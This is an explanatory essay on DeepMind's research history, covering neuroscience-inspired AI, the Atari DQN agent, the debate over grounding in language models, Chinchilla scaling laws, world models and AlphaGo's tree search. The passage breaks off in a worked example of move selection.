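Hassabis gave two reasons for starting from the brain: very few of the possible designs for a mind are likely to work, and the brain is the only proof that any of them does. He still calls it the only existence proof in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), although he now also expects large general-purpose models like those behind today's chatbots to be the backbone of any AGI.

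The other reason was that researchers could use neuroscience to decide which existing methods deserved more work. If a method performs badly in a computer but the brain depends on it, its problems are probably worth fixing. Reinforcement learning is a good example, since many people had told Legg that it had nothing to do with AGI. However, the brain's use of a method is evidence that it can work, but not that it is the easiest method for a computer.

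In 2010 Hassabis gave HMAX, a vision system from Tomaso Poggio's group at MIT, as his example of a brain-inspired algorithm, and he considered it the state of the art. Some cells in the visual cortex respond to a feature, such as a vertical edge, at one particular place, while others respond to it anywhere nearby. HMAX alternates between these two kinds of response, so it can still recognise an object that has moved a little. Two years later AlexNet, which had a broadly similar arrangement, did much better at recognising images. It learned its features from more than a million labelled pictures, whereas the designers of HMAX had fixed many of its features in advance. The brain-inspired structure was good, but it needed a large dataset and fast graphics chips to be really useful.

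Hassabis most wanted neuroscience to explain how the brain gets from perception to concepts. He said that machine learning had no good algorithm for getting from images to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is or how heavy something is. He returned to this in 2012, when *Nature* published several short essays on whether the brain is a good model for machine intelligence. Brooks and Hassabis took opposite sides in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*. Hassabis argued that if researchers knew how concepts form from perception, they could ground the symbols of an artificial language in sensory experience. On this view, a system should learn about the world through its senses before it learns words, which is hard to reconcile with learning from text alone.

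The blogger at HTM Watch doubted that concepts needed a separate explanation. Because everything people know ultimately comes from their senses, the blogger guessed that a system with enough layers might form more and more abstract ideas from sensory data without any special mechanism. Hassabis had shown only that no one yet had such an algorithm, so the blogger could still be right.

### Memory and imagination

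Hassabis's doctoral work on the hippocampus suggested that memory and imagination share mechanisms in the brain, which gave him a particular reason to expect neuroscience to help in building AI. An agent with similar mechanisms could plan by building a scene from pieces of past experience, picturing where each action would lead and choosing the best one.

A simple temporal-difference learner can't do this, because it stores only how good each situation is. Suppose a rat learns to press a lever for food, and the same food later makes it ill in another cage. A rat with a model of its world can work out that the lever now leads to food that will make it ill. A rat with only stored values keeps pressing until it has had enough bad results at the lever itself. Hassabis and colleagues therefore call learning without a model inflexible, and add that it needs a great deal of experience.

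There was some evidence that animals use the hippocampus to plan. When a rat pauses at a junction in a maze, ripples of activity in its hippocampus resemble the activity that appears later as it runs along the available paths. The rat seems to imagine each route before choosing. But Hassabis and colleagues wrote in 2017 that it was still uncertain how the brain moves such a simulation forward. DeepMind could learn much more from this research about what to aim for than about how to build it.

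### Early objections

A commenter on *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* had read a fair number of neuroscience papers over the previous year and found nothing that seemed distinctly relevant to AGI. Even research on the hippocampus, which looked deep enough to reveal something about algorithms, had given the commenter only one new idea and no sense of when the rest would become clear. Legg replied that the brain's use of reinforcement learning was a good hint for AGI designers, which is a fair answer about relevance but doesn't address timing. He thought the cortex, the harder half of the problem, would keep neuroscientists busy for years.

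The other essays in *Nature* challenged the use of the brain as a guide more directly. Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought the comparison was circular. Alan Turing had modelled his abstract computer on a person doing calculations, neuroscientists had then modelled the brain as a computer, and AI researchers now proposed to model computers on the brain. Dennis Bray, a physiologist at Cambridge, objected that a single synapse contains hundreds of different proteins and that nobody knew the detailed circuitry of any brain region. His objection applies to brain simulation, an approach Hassabis had already rejected.

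Amnon Shashua, a co-founder of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, made the objection that looks best in hindsight. He argued that brains and computers suit different methods, because signals travel about 100,000 to a million times more slowly in the brain than in a processor, and a computer has far more short-term memory. Mobileye's system had needed millions of pictures to learn to detect pedestrians, far more than a person needs, but the computer could easily handle that many. Shashua still thought that understanding the brain's algorithms would help AI enormously. But if he was right about the hardware, some of those algorithms solve problems that computers don't have, such as slow signals and a shortage of examples.

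The company Numenta tried to copy the brain more literally. Its co-founder Jeff Hawkins claimed that no other machine-learning model matched the anatomy of the cortex nearly as well as Numenta's method, hierarchical temporal memory. In December 2010 HTM Watch reported that the latest version had serious problems scaling up on ordinary processors and that graphics chips hadn't helped much. The networks that succeeded soon afterwards resembled the brain much more loosely but ran very well on graphics chips. Their success supports both Hassabis's decision to leave out the wiring and Shashua's view that a method should suit the computer that runs it.

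### The Atari agent of 2015

DeepMind published the plan's first large result in *Nature* in February 2015. Its agent, the deep Q-network (DQN), learnt to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) explains that the agent received only the pixels on the screen, the available actions and the score. The researchers used the same network design and settings for every game but trained a new network for each.

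The agent used Q-learning, one of the variants Legg had mentioned. It estimates a value for each action in each situation, Q(s, a), and updates it much as before:

- Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

"Max" means the value of the best action available in the next situation. For a very small game, a program could keep these values in a table. An Atari screen can show too many different images for that, so DQN used a neural network to estimate the values from the pixels. The network received the last four frames together, because a single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving. After training, the agent usually chose the action with the highest estimated value.

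DQN beat previous machine-learning methods in 43 of the 49 games. In more than half of them it reached over 75% of the level of a professional games tester. Kumaran and Hassabis calculate this level as follows:

- 100 × (agent's score − random score) / (tester's score − random score)

In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, random play scored about 2 points, the tester about 32 and DQN about 401. DQN learned to dig a tunnel through one end of the wall and let the ball bounce around behind the bricks. But it scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb down ladders and avoid a skull to reach a key before earning any points. An agent that starts with random moves almost never reaches the key, so it gets no reward to learn from.

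DQN also learnt slowly. It trained on about 38 days of play for each game, while the human tester had about two hours of practice. The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN because, as Kumaran and Hassabis point out, people already know how a ball bounces off a wall. But Hassabis had hoped to give machines that kind of prior knowledge.

Kumaran and Hassabis say the most important of DQN's new features was experience replay, which they call "neurobiologically inspired". DQN stored past moments of play and trained on random samples from them. They compare this with the way the hippocampus reactivates recent experiences during rest. When they turned replay off, performance fell severely.

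The team's tests on five of the games show more exactly how replay compared with an engineering trick, which was to calculate the learning targets with a copy of the network that stayed frozen for thousands of steps at a time. Otherwise the targets would shift every time the network learnt something. In Breakout, these shorter test runs gave a score of about 317 with both features, 241 without the frozen copy and 10 without replay. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the scores were about 2,900, 820 and 1,000. Replay was much more important in Breakout, but the frozen copy mattered slightly more in Seaquest. The deep network was also essential. When the researchers replaced it with a simple linear function, the Breakout score fell to 3.

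It's also doubtful how much replay owed to neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues wrote that theories about the brain's memory systems directly inspired it. But the computer scientist Long-Ji Lin had described experience replay in 1992 as a way for programs to learn more from each experience. Neuroscience may still have led the DeepMind team to use the existing algorithm.

The other parts have a similar history. Temporal-difference learning came from research on animal behaviour that was more than 30 years old by 2015, and the network's layered design went back to recordings from the visual cortex in the 1950s. Engineers had long since turned both into working algorithms. DeepMind's main achievement was to make the parts work together reliably on a hard problem, using graphics chips and software that ran the games quickly. The newer discoveries that had excited Legg in 2009 contributed little.

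DQN also implemented only part of Legg's design. Its network performed some of the functions of a cortex, but it took just four frames as input and produced values for actions. It did not learn to predict what would happen on the screen, so it was neither generative nor temporal in Legg's sense. 33rd Square (2015) reported that DeepMind was already moving on to concepts and memory, and to 3D games, Go, simulations and eventually robotics.

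### What DeepMind credited to neuroscience in 2017

In July 2017 Hassabis, Dharshan Kumaran, Christopher Summerfield and Matthew Botvinick argued in the journal *Neuron* that AI research should draw on neuroscience. All four had trained or worked in neuroscience as well as AI. They traced neural networks to attempts in the 1940s to describe what nerve cells compute, and credited neuroscience or psychology with many later methods. The table gives some of their examples.

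| Method | What it does | Origin, according to Hassabis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | Finds simple features in small patches of an image and combines them layer by layer | Recordings from single cells in the visual cortex |
| Dropout | Ignores random units during training, so the network can't rely too much on any of them | The randomness of nerve-cell firing |
| Temporal-difference learning | Learns from changes in predicted reward | Conditioning experiments on animals |
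| Visual attention | Looks at one part of an image at a time | Shifts of attention in primate vision |
| Long short-term memory | Holds information until the network needs it | Earlier networks with roots in neuroscience |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Protects the parameters that earlier tasks depend on | Synapses that stay stable after learning |

Neuroscience's influence on convolutional networks is well documented, but the case for its influence on long short-term memory is weaker. Hassabis and colleagues point to "close parallels" with earlier networks, but its inventors designed it to solve the mathematical problem of error signals fading over long sequences. The list also leaves out brain-inspired methods that failed, so it can't show how often the brain is a good guide.

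Backpropagation, the procedure that trains almost every modern neural network, is the most awkward case. It works backwards from the network's final error to calculate how each parameter should change. Hassabis and colleagues acknowledge that many researchers had considered it biologically implausible, partly because a real synapse seems to have access only to local information. They describe recent research on how the brain might do something similar. Here engineers had a working algorithm first, and neuroscientists then looked for it in the brain.

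Hassabis and colleagues concede that neuroscience has rarely given AI a complete solution that engineers could reuse. More often it has raised useful questions and offered first leads. *AI and Neuroscience* (Hassabis, Summerfield and Botvinick, 2017), a summary for DeepMind's website, calls ideas from neuroscience an "often overlooked contribution" and mentions new statistical methods and greater processing power as other causes of progress. This is a weaker claim than Hassabis made in 2010, when he planned to find the brain's algorithms and implement them in an AGI.

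They name four areas in which AI still lacked important human abilities and neuroscience could help:

- **Understanding the physical world.** Infants already know something about objects, space and number. A few new networks could predict how balls would bounce or answer questions about a scene, but most AI systems had no such knowledge.
- **Learning efficiently.** People can recognise an unfamiliar handwritten character after seeing it once, which was difficult for standard AI systems.
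- **Transferring knowledge.** Someone who can drive one car can usually drive another. DeepMind had had some success in transferring skills from a simulated robot arm to a real one, but how people transfer more abstract knowledge was unknown.
- **Imagination and planning.** Agents such as DQN mostly reacted to what was on the screen. Some generative models could produce realistic views of a maze 150 to 200 frames after the last real image, but using such models to plan was still a challenge for future work.

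Eight years into Legg's ten-year forecast, DeepMind had early versions of the generative models he had predicted, but they didn't yet perform the cortex's function in an agent. Under the last heading, Hassabis and colleagues describe perhaps the hardest challenge for AI research, which is to build an agent that can plan hierarchically, be truly creative and solve problems that people can't.

Much of this list came from a field that Legg had dismissed. When Carl Shulman cited Josh Tenenbaum against Legg's forecast, Legg called the cognitive science he had seen "shaky and speculative" and said the solid answers came from machine learning and neuroscience. Yet Hassabis and colleagues rely on a 2016 paper by Tenenbaum and other cognitive scientists to identify what machines couldn't do in both physical understanding and efficient learning.

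Hassabis's 2010 question of how the brain forms concepts from perception was also still open. The most promising lead involved grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves and so provide a kind of map. One brain-imaging study suggested that people use a similar code to organise abstract categories. Hassabis and colleagues found this very interesting but wrote that it needed much more work.

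Language was not one of the four areas. Hassabis and colleagues mention machine translation as a recent success for attention, the technique of selecting the most relevant information at each step. Five weeks before their paper appeared, researchers at Google published the transformer, a translation network that relied almost entirely on attention.

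## Why the founders doubted language models, and what changed their minds

DeepMind's founders rejected language as a starting point in their 2010 business plan, which referred to "the mistaken yet highly influential hypotheses… that language is intelligence expressed". Sebastian Mallaby quotes the passage in his biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), in a chapter excerpted in UX Magazine. The founders disagreed with the idea that mastering language would make a machine intelligent. Hassabis thought language was only a system of symbols, and that an intelligent machine would have to experience the world, either through a robot's body or by acting in a simulation.

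### The dropped glass

Hassabis used to ask himself how much someone would know after reading all of Wikipedia. He thought they would know quite a lot, but probably not how the physical world works. He picked up a glass and told Mallaby that such a reader probably wouldn't understand that it would smash if he dropped it. He also said that someone who has never picked anything up can read that a glass weighs 300 grams but can't imagine what that feels like.

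This is the grounding problem, the question of how a symbol is connected to the thing it stands for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who named it in 1990, compared it to learning Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where every definition leads to more symbols. Hassabis's example was a 1990s AI database containing the statement "a dog has legs". When shown a real dog, the system could not match the word "legs" to the right pixels.

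He also mentioned a theory from neuroscience that an animal has to act in the world to perceive it properly. The best-known evidence is a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, in which one kitten walked around a small carousel and pulled another along in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the one that walked learnt to guide its movements normally by sight.

The dog example shows a problem with databases that people type in by hand, which most researchers had given up on by 2010, while the glass example shows a problem with any system that learns only from text. The founders had little reason to separate the two problems at the time, since the best language models still counted short sequences of words.

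Hassabis also doubted language models because human life is so varied. He told Mallaby that, five or ten years earlier, he would have estimated that possible human behaviours amounted to something like 10⁵⁰ bits of information. No library could hold more than a tiny fraction of that, so a machine that learnt from text would keep encountering situations its training had not covered.

### How next-word prediction works

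Suppose a transformer has to continue the text "She dropped the glass and it". The model first splits the text into tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, then passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention updates each token's list with information from the tokens before it.

To update "it", the network calculates a score for each earlier token. Suppose it gives "glass" a score of 3, "dropped" 1 and "She" 0, and ignore the other words. The network raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives weights of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The new list for "it" then contains mostly information from "glass". The scores come from parameters that the network learns. A second step processes each token separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability to every token that could come next.

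The loss measures how bad the prediction was. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token is "smashed" and the model gave it a 10% probability, the loss is 2.3. At 50%, the loss is 0.7. Training lowers the average loss over the whole text. To write something new, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

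The essayist Gwern (2020), in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, explains why learning to predict text might produce something like understanding, which isn't obvious. The essay follows a model that predicts one character at a time. Before it has learned anything, the model needs 8 bits to encode each character. Learning letter frequencies brings this down to about 5 bits, and learning spelling to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits its sentences begin to make sense. After that, each improvement is tiny and requires more knowledge. For example, a model that always picks the right pronoun for a woman called Janelle saves less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. People need about 0.7 bits, and to match them a model would have to learn, for instance, that ice cream in a freezer doesn't melt.

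Gwern called this argument "logically impeccable" but had never found it convincing. A perfect predictor would have to understand the text, but training one might need more text than exists, or a model might use all its capacity on spelling and trivia. These doubts are close to Hassabis's worry about the variety of human life. Whether text was enough depended on how fast the loss would fall, and researchers could only find that out by training models.

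### Scaling laws and Chinchilla

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it learns from. Researchers at OpenAI published an influential set in January 2020. Two years later Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised them at DeepMind after training more than 400 models. Their formula, for a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, is:

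- loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can know exactly what a writer will put next. It is roughly 0.6 bits per character, at the low end of the range Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 by asking people to guess the next letter. The second term is the loss added by having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the loss added by having limited text.

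Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a bigger model and more text. OpenAI's results implied that with ten times the computation, a developer should make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, to a little over three times their original size. If they were right, DeepMind's largest language model, Gopher, was much too big for its training text. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, with roughly the same amount of computation. The losses in the table come from putting each model's numbers into the formula.

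| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Cost of limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| PIQA, physical common sense | 81.8% | 81.8% |

Chinchilla's smaller size makes its predictions slightly worse, but the extra text improves them by almost three times as much. Overall, its loss falls by less than 0.06, so it gives the correct next token about 6% more probability on average. That small change came with a 7.6-point rise on MMLU. A group of 73 forecasters had expected the best model to reach 63.4% by June 2023, and Chinchilla passed that more than a year early.

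The exact constants are less certain than they look. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods, and the third gave one exponent an uncertainty range only 0.001 wide. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, partly reconstructed their data and found such ranges implausibly narrow. The full-scale comparison also relied on only two runs, Chinchilla and Gopher, whose training procedures differed slightly. Still, the main result has held up. It became a rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter, although *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget. A company that expects millions of users often trains a smaller model on far more text, because a small model is cheaper to run. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was trained on more than 200 tokens per parameter.

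A scaling law predicts the average loss but not what a model will be able to do. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on formal logic and college mathematics even though its overall loss was lower. In 2020 Gwern knew of nobody who could say which abilities a further fall in loss would bring. The founders could therefore have accepted every scaling law and still doubted that lowering the loss would give a model an understanding of glasses.

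### Why text was enough

Hassabis told Mallaby that grounding was the first thing he had misjudged, and that language is "more inherently grounded than we thought". He attributed this partly to human feedback, since the people AI companies pay to test their models and rate the answers have experienced the world directly. He had made the same point in October 2023 on a panel at MIT's Center for Brains, Minds and Machines, saying that some grounding seeps into the models this way (transcript, CBMM 2023).

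Human feedback can't be the main explanation, because models did well on questions about the physical world before they were trained on any. In the PIQA test, the task is to choose which of two methods would achieve a practical goal, such as separating an egg yolk from the white with a plastic bottle. Guessing would score 50%, and people score about 95%. GPT-3 scored 81.0% and Chinchilla 81.8%, and both had learnt only by predicting text.

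The amount of feedback was also very small. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, people wrote answers to about 13,000 prompts and ranked the model's answers to about 33,000. Each ranking covered at most nine answers, which can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits of information and all the rankings together carry less than 80 kilobytes. That is enough to teach a model which of its possible answers people prefer, but too little to teach it how objects behave.

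A better explanation is that the people who wrote the training text were grounded. They had dropped glasses and lifted suitcases, and their writing reflects this. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark at MIT showed that a simple calculation on Llama 2's internal activity as it processed a place's name could recover the place's approximate latitude and longitude. The model had never seen a map, but people mention nearby places together. Similarly, people who are blind from birth learn a great deal about colour from conversation. But they can connect words to their other senses, so their case shows only that language can fill a gap in experience, not replace all of it.

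The results for PIQA, a test of physical common sense, also give Hassabis's old view some support. Chinchilla was trained on almost five times as much text as Gopher and did much better on exams, but its PIQA score was the same. There was still room to improve, since models that had trained on similar questions reached 90.1%. One test is weak evidence, but the result fits the idea that models learn what people write down more easily than what people take for granted.

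Hassabis's second explanation was that human experience is less varied than he had thought. There are about 14 trillion words on the internet, and models that learnt from a few trillion tokens can handle most of what people do. He concluded that there are only around ten trillion possible human experiences.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Chess has more than 10⁴⁰ positions, but its rules fit on a page, and a program can learn to play well from a tiny fraction of them. A learner doesn't need an example of every case if the cases follow patterns. The success of language models therefore suggests that human behaviour is more regular than Hassabis expected, but not that there is so little of it. His prediction that the models would fail also depended on the unstated assumption that a model would have to see most behaviours to predict them.

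The internet can also leave out whole kinds of experience, however large it is. An audience member at the MIT panel said he couldn't describe what he does and senses when he handles an object. More text won't help a model learn a skill that nobody can put into words.

### Language models and Legg's cortex

In 2009 Legg guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex, in the form of hierarchical temporal generative models. In 2023 he told Patel that a language model's weights seemed like the synapses of the cortex.

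The word "generative" fits a language model exactly. "Temporal" fits less well, because a language model predicts the next word in a text, and a sentence about a second can be as long as a sentence about a century. "Hierarchical" is the weakest match. Chinchilla has 80 layers, and later layers can represent more abstract things, but every layer updates every token, and nothing in the design makes the upper layers work on a slower timescale.

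The greater difference is that Legg wanted his substitute cortex to interpret sights and sounds, while the language models of 2019 and 2020 had no senses and worked from descriptions that people had already written. They did the abstract part of the cortex's work but not the perception. Legg's date for a powerful general predictor was about right, but the agent he had in mind still needed a way to perceive the world.

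### DeepMind's turn to language

DeepMind announced Gopher in December 2021, 19 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. It followed with Chinchilla in March 2022 and Gato in May. Gato applied the training method of language models to agents. A single network with 1.2 billion parameters could play Atari games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a real robot arm. The researchers converted everything into tokens, including button presses and the arm's joint movements, and trained the network to predict the next token.

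Gato reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks. But it learnt by imitating examples, many of which came from agents trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so it combined skills that those agents had already learnt. Nando de Freitas, who led the work, announced on Twitter that the game was over and that everything was now about scale, though he also listed better memory among the things still needed. When Patel asked why Gato had had so little influence, Legg said it was early days. He expected models to get a much more grounded understanding once they learnt from a lot of video.

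By September 2022 DeepMind also had a chatbot, Sparrow, which it had built from Chinchilla and improved with human feedback. It published a paper about Sparrow but didn't release the chatbot to the public. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. DeepMind therefore had most of the necessary technology when ChatGPT appeared but lacked a product. Five months later Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime". *Book review*, a post about the biography on the forum LessWrong, quotes the remark.

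Google announced the merger of DeepMind and Google Brain that same April, and the combined lab released Gemini in December 2023. Gemini was trained on text, images, sound and video from the start, which answered part of the founders' objection to learning from language alone. Google reported that the largest version scored 90.0% on MMLU, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. To get that score, the model generated 32 answers to each question. With the simpler method that DeepMind had used for Chinchilla, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's 86.4%.

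Hassabis's interest in language models seems not to have lasted as long as the company's commitment to them. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*, cites two unnamed people who said he had gradually handed Gemini over to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded him in August 2026. By then Google's models were about six months behind the best in coding, and a Gemini update planned for June had not appeared, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind boss steps down* (2026).

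### Did DeepMind underrate scaling?

In 2020, Gwern accused DeepMind of believing only a "weak scaling hypothesis". On this view, researchers have to invent the parts of an artificial mind one at a time, guided by the brain, and large computers mainly help them search for the right algorithms. OpenAI's leaders held a stronger version, in which a simple network develops most of these parts by itself if it is large enough and has enough data. Gwern thought DeepMind had the people, money and hardware to build GPT-3 but lacked the conviction.

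The best evidence for the charge is that, by OpenAI's estimates, training GPT-3 took only about twice as much computation as training AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind had presented in 2017. Attitudes seem to have mattered too. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis and his colleagues disparaged OpenAI's work as "all brute force and no intelligence". The reviewer's own, more specific claim is that DeepMind underestimated scaling laws around 2019 and fell behind for a while as a result.

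Hassabis remembers changing his mind at about that time. He told the panel in October 2023 that four or five years earlier he had realised AI was becoming a matter of engineering and moving away from the brain, as the scaling laws seemed to start holding. That would be late 2018 or 2019, before OpenAI published its scaling laws. He may have noticed the trend early, perhaps from GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019. But he also told CBMM that five years earlier he would have been arguing about how machines could form abstract concepts and whether they needed grounding in the real world. The change is hard to date exactly. DeepMind published nothing on the scale of GPT-3 until the end of 2021.

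The usual defence is that DeepMind pursued several approaches at once and moved its resources when the results came in. The Substack post *Book Review* (2026), also about Mallaby's biography, defends the pursuit of several approaches. It argues that the method could change again before AGI, so it was reasonable for Hassabis to look for a new one, although his recent bets haven't succeeded. His earlier bet on AlphaFold 2 did succeed. In 2020, the year of GPT-3, it predicted protein structures far more accurately than any other program, and it too relied on attention.

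The defence explains why DeepMind didn't stake the whole company on language, but not why a laboratory with a broad portfolio left out an experiment that cost twice as much as one it had already run. A portfolio is supposed to include cheap tests of ideas its owners doubt. DeepMind did move once OpenAI's results came in.

### Legg's reading through AIXI

Legg has a different account, in which language models fit the theory he started from, AIXI. AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent by Marcus Hutter, who supervised Legg's doctoral thesis. It begins with a method of prediction called Solomonoff induction, which uses every computer program that would reproduce what the agent has observed so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. The prediction is the weighted average of what these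 programs produce next.

AIXI turns this predictor into an agent by adding search and reward. For each possible sequence of actions, it uses the weighted programs to predict the observations and rewards that would follow, then takes the first step of the best plan. No computer can run it, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which will finish.

In 2023 Legg told Patel that recent progress was "very aligned" with his thesis. He said that large language models are extremely good sequence predictors, so most of the hard work is already done, and that turning them into a powerful general agent is "just sort of another step".

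Legg's earlier work showed some foresight. MC-AIXI, the game-playing program he described at Birkbeck in 2009, already combined a learned predictor with search and reward. Patel pointed out that Legg had discussed filling in missing words as a possible test of intelligence in his 2008 thesis, and that task closely resembles how language models are trained. Even Gwern, who accused DeepMind of lacking conviction, counted Legg among the few who had believed in large neural networks early.

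But Legg had not proposed training the predictor on the world's text, and DeepMind did not act as if a good sequence predictor would solve most of the problem. Its Atari agent learnt the value of actions without predicting the screen. AIXI is also so general that almost any successful AI could look like a step towards it. If agents that learnt from reward had reached AGI first, Legg could have said that they approximated AIXI's choice of actions. Gwern had counted AIXI among the algorithms that solve AI in theory but would need a computer larger than the universe, and wondered whether text prediction was another.

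The comparison also leaves out that AIXI's predictor predicts what will happen if the agent takes a particular action, whereas a language model predicts what a writer will put next. This difference matters when a model has to act. A model can learn from weather reports that storms follow a falling barometer without learning that pushing the needle down won't cause a storm. So Legg held the theory before the turn to language models, but the idea that text prediction had nearly fulfilled it came afterwards.

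### What remains of the grounding claim

Pietro Perona, a computer-vision researcher at Caltech, defended a version of the old objection on the CBMM panel. He said that correlations are enough for prediction, but that a machine has to understand causes to change the world, and must be able to carry out experiments to understand them. Text contains reports of other people's experiments, so a language model can learn a good deal about causes from it, but it can't test a new idea just by reading. Hassabis, by then less worried than Perona, told the audience not to make too much of the idea that embodied intelligence is different. He expected similar methods to work for robotics within a few years.

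DeepMind has since gone back to simulated worlds, but it now builds them with neural networks. The first Genie, presented in February 2024, learnt from videos of two-dimensional platform games, with no record of which buttons the players had pressed. The network had to represent the change from each frame to the next as one of eight unlabelled actions, and some of these came to correspond to moves such as going left and jumping. This poses a problem for the theory that perception depends on acting, since Genie learnt something about action from video alone.

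Genie 3, from August 2025, generates a three-dimensional world from a written description and lets a user move around in it at 24 frames a second. If someone paints a wall, looks away and turns back, the paint is usually still there. DeepMind said a world stays largely consistent for a few minutes and the model retains what a place looked like for about one minute. Users had a small range of possible actions, and the model had trouble with several independent characters in the same scene. In one demonstration, the snow didn't move properly around a skier.

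A realistic video is also weak evidence that the model that made it understands physics. In January 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave several video generators the opening seconds of filmed experiments and compared their predictions with what happened. The models did badly, and those that made the most realistic videos were not the best at physics. Newer models may do better.

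A better test is whether an agent can use what it learns in such a world. Dreamer 4, which three Google DeepMind researchers presented in September 2025, learnt a model of the game Minecraft from about 2,500 hours of recorded play and then practised only inside that model. It found diamonds in the real game in fewer than 1% of attempts, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The model learnt most of what it needed about the effects of actions from about 100 hours of video that included the players' inputs. It therefore needed some experience of acting, but much less than the founders' plan had assumed.

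SIMA 2, an agent DeepMind presented in November 2025, connects this work to language. It plays video games by watching the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse, and a Gemini model interprets its instructions. When a researcher told it to go to the house the colour of a ripe tomato, it worked out that ripe tomatoes are red and walked to the red house. This is almost exactly what Hassabis's database couldn't do with a dog's legs. SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, and it could follow instructions in games it had not trained on and in worlds that Genie 3 generated.

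In the business plan, the founders had expected understanding to come from acting in a world and language to come later. DeepMind built SIMA 2 in the opposite order, starting with a language model that could already describe things like tomatoes. DeepMind reported that the agent still struggled with long tasks, remembered only its recent actions and had difficulty with precise movements. SIMA 2 also has no sense of touch, so although it can walk over to a glass in a game, its training doesn't include how heavy a glass feels.

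## Reinforcement learning, search and planning

Before 2020, DeepMind was best known for agents that learn from reward. Its 2015 Atari agent reacted to the screen without predicting what would happen next. AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players a year later, learned from reward and also searched ahead before each move. Systems built on language models have since used both reinforcement learning and search.

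### How AlphaGo chose its moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A typical position allows about 250 moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can examine every continuation. Chess programs of the time judged positions with rules that experts had written, but *Learning to Play* (2026) says Go is so subtle that no scientist found rules that worked.

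AlphaGo learnt its judgement instead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes its two main neural networks. One of them, the policy network, gives each legal move a probability. It learnt to predict human moves from 30 million positions in games on an online server, and in new positions its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train a copy in games against earlier versions of itself. The copy beat the original network in more than 80% of their games.

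The value network estimates who will win from a given position. The researchers trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the improved policy network played against itself. When they instead used every position from a set of human games, the network memorised the results, because successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same winner.

To choose a move, AlphaGo built a tree of possible continuations by repeating four steps thousands of times:

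1. **Selection.** It follows promising moves through the tree until it reaches the edge of what it has examined.
2. **Expansion.** It adds the new position, and the policy network gives a probability to each move from there.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network predicts the result. A faster, cruder policy also plays the game to the end, and AlphaGo averages the two results.
4. **Backup.** It adds this estimate to the running average of every move on the path.

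At the end it plays the move it has visited most often. In the selection step, it picks the move with the highest score under this rule:

- score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. P is the probability the policy network gives it, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term is a bonus for moves that look plausible but that the search has rarely tried.

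The network that imitated people worked better for the move probabilities than the stronger copy trained by reinforcement learning. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a more varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one.

### Move 37

AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and won four of the five games. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to the professional commentators. Hassabis (2026) writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place to win. According to a statement reproduced by History of Information, the chance of a person playing that move was 1 in 10,000.

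Suppose the search has already run 10,000 times from a position like this one, and c is 5. The numbers below are invented, except the rare move's probability.

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual move | 0.4 | 7,999 | 0.024 | 0.025 | 0.049 |
| Second choice | 0.1 | 2,001 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.048 |
| Rare move | 0.0001 | 0 | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

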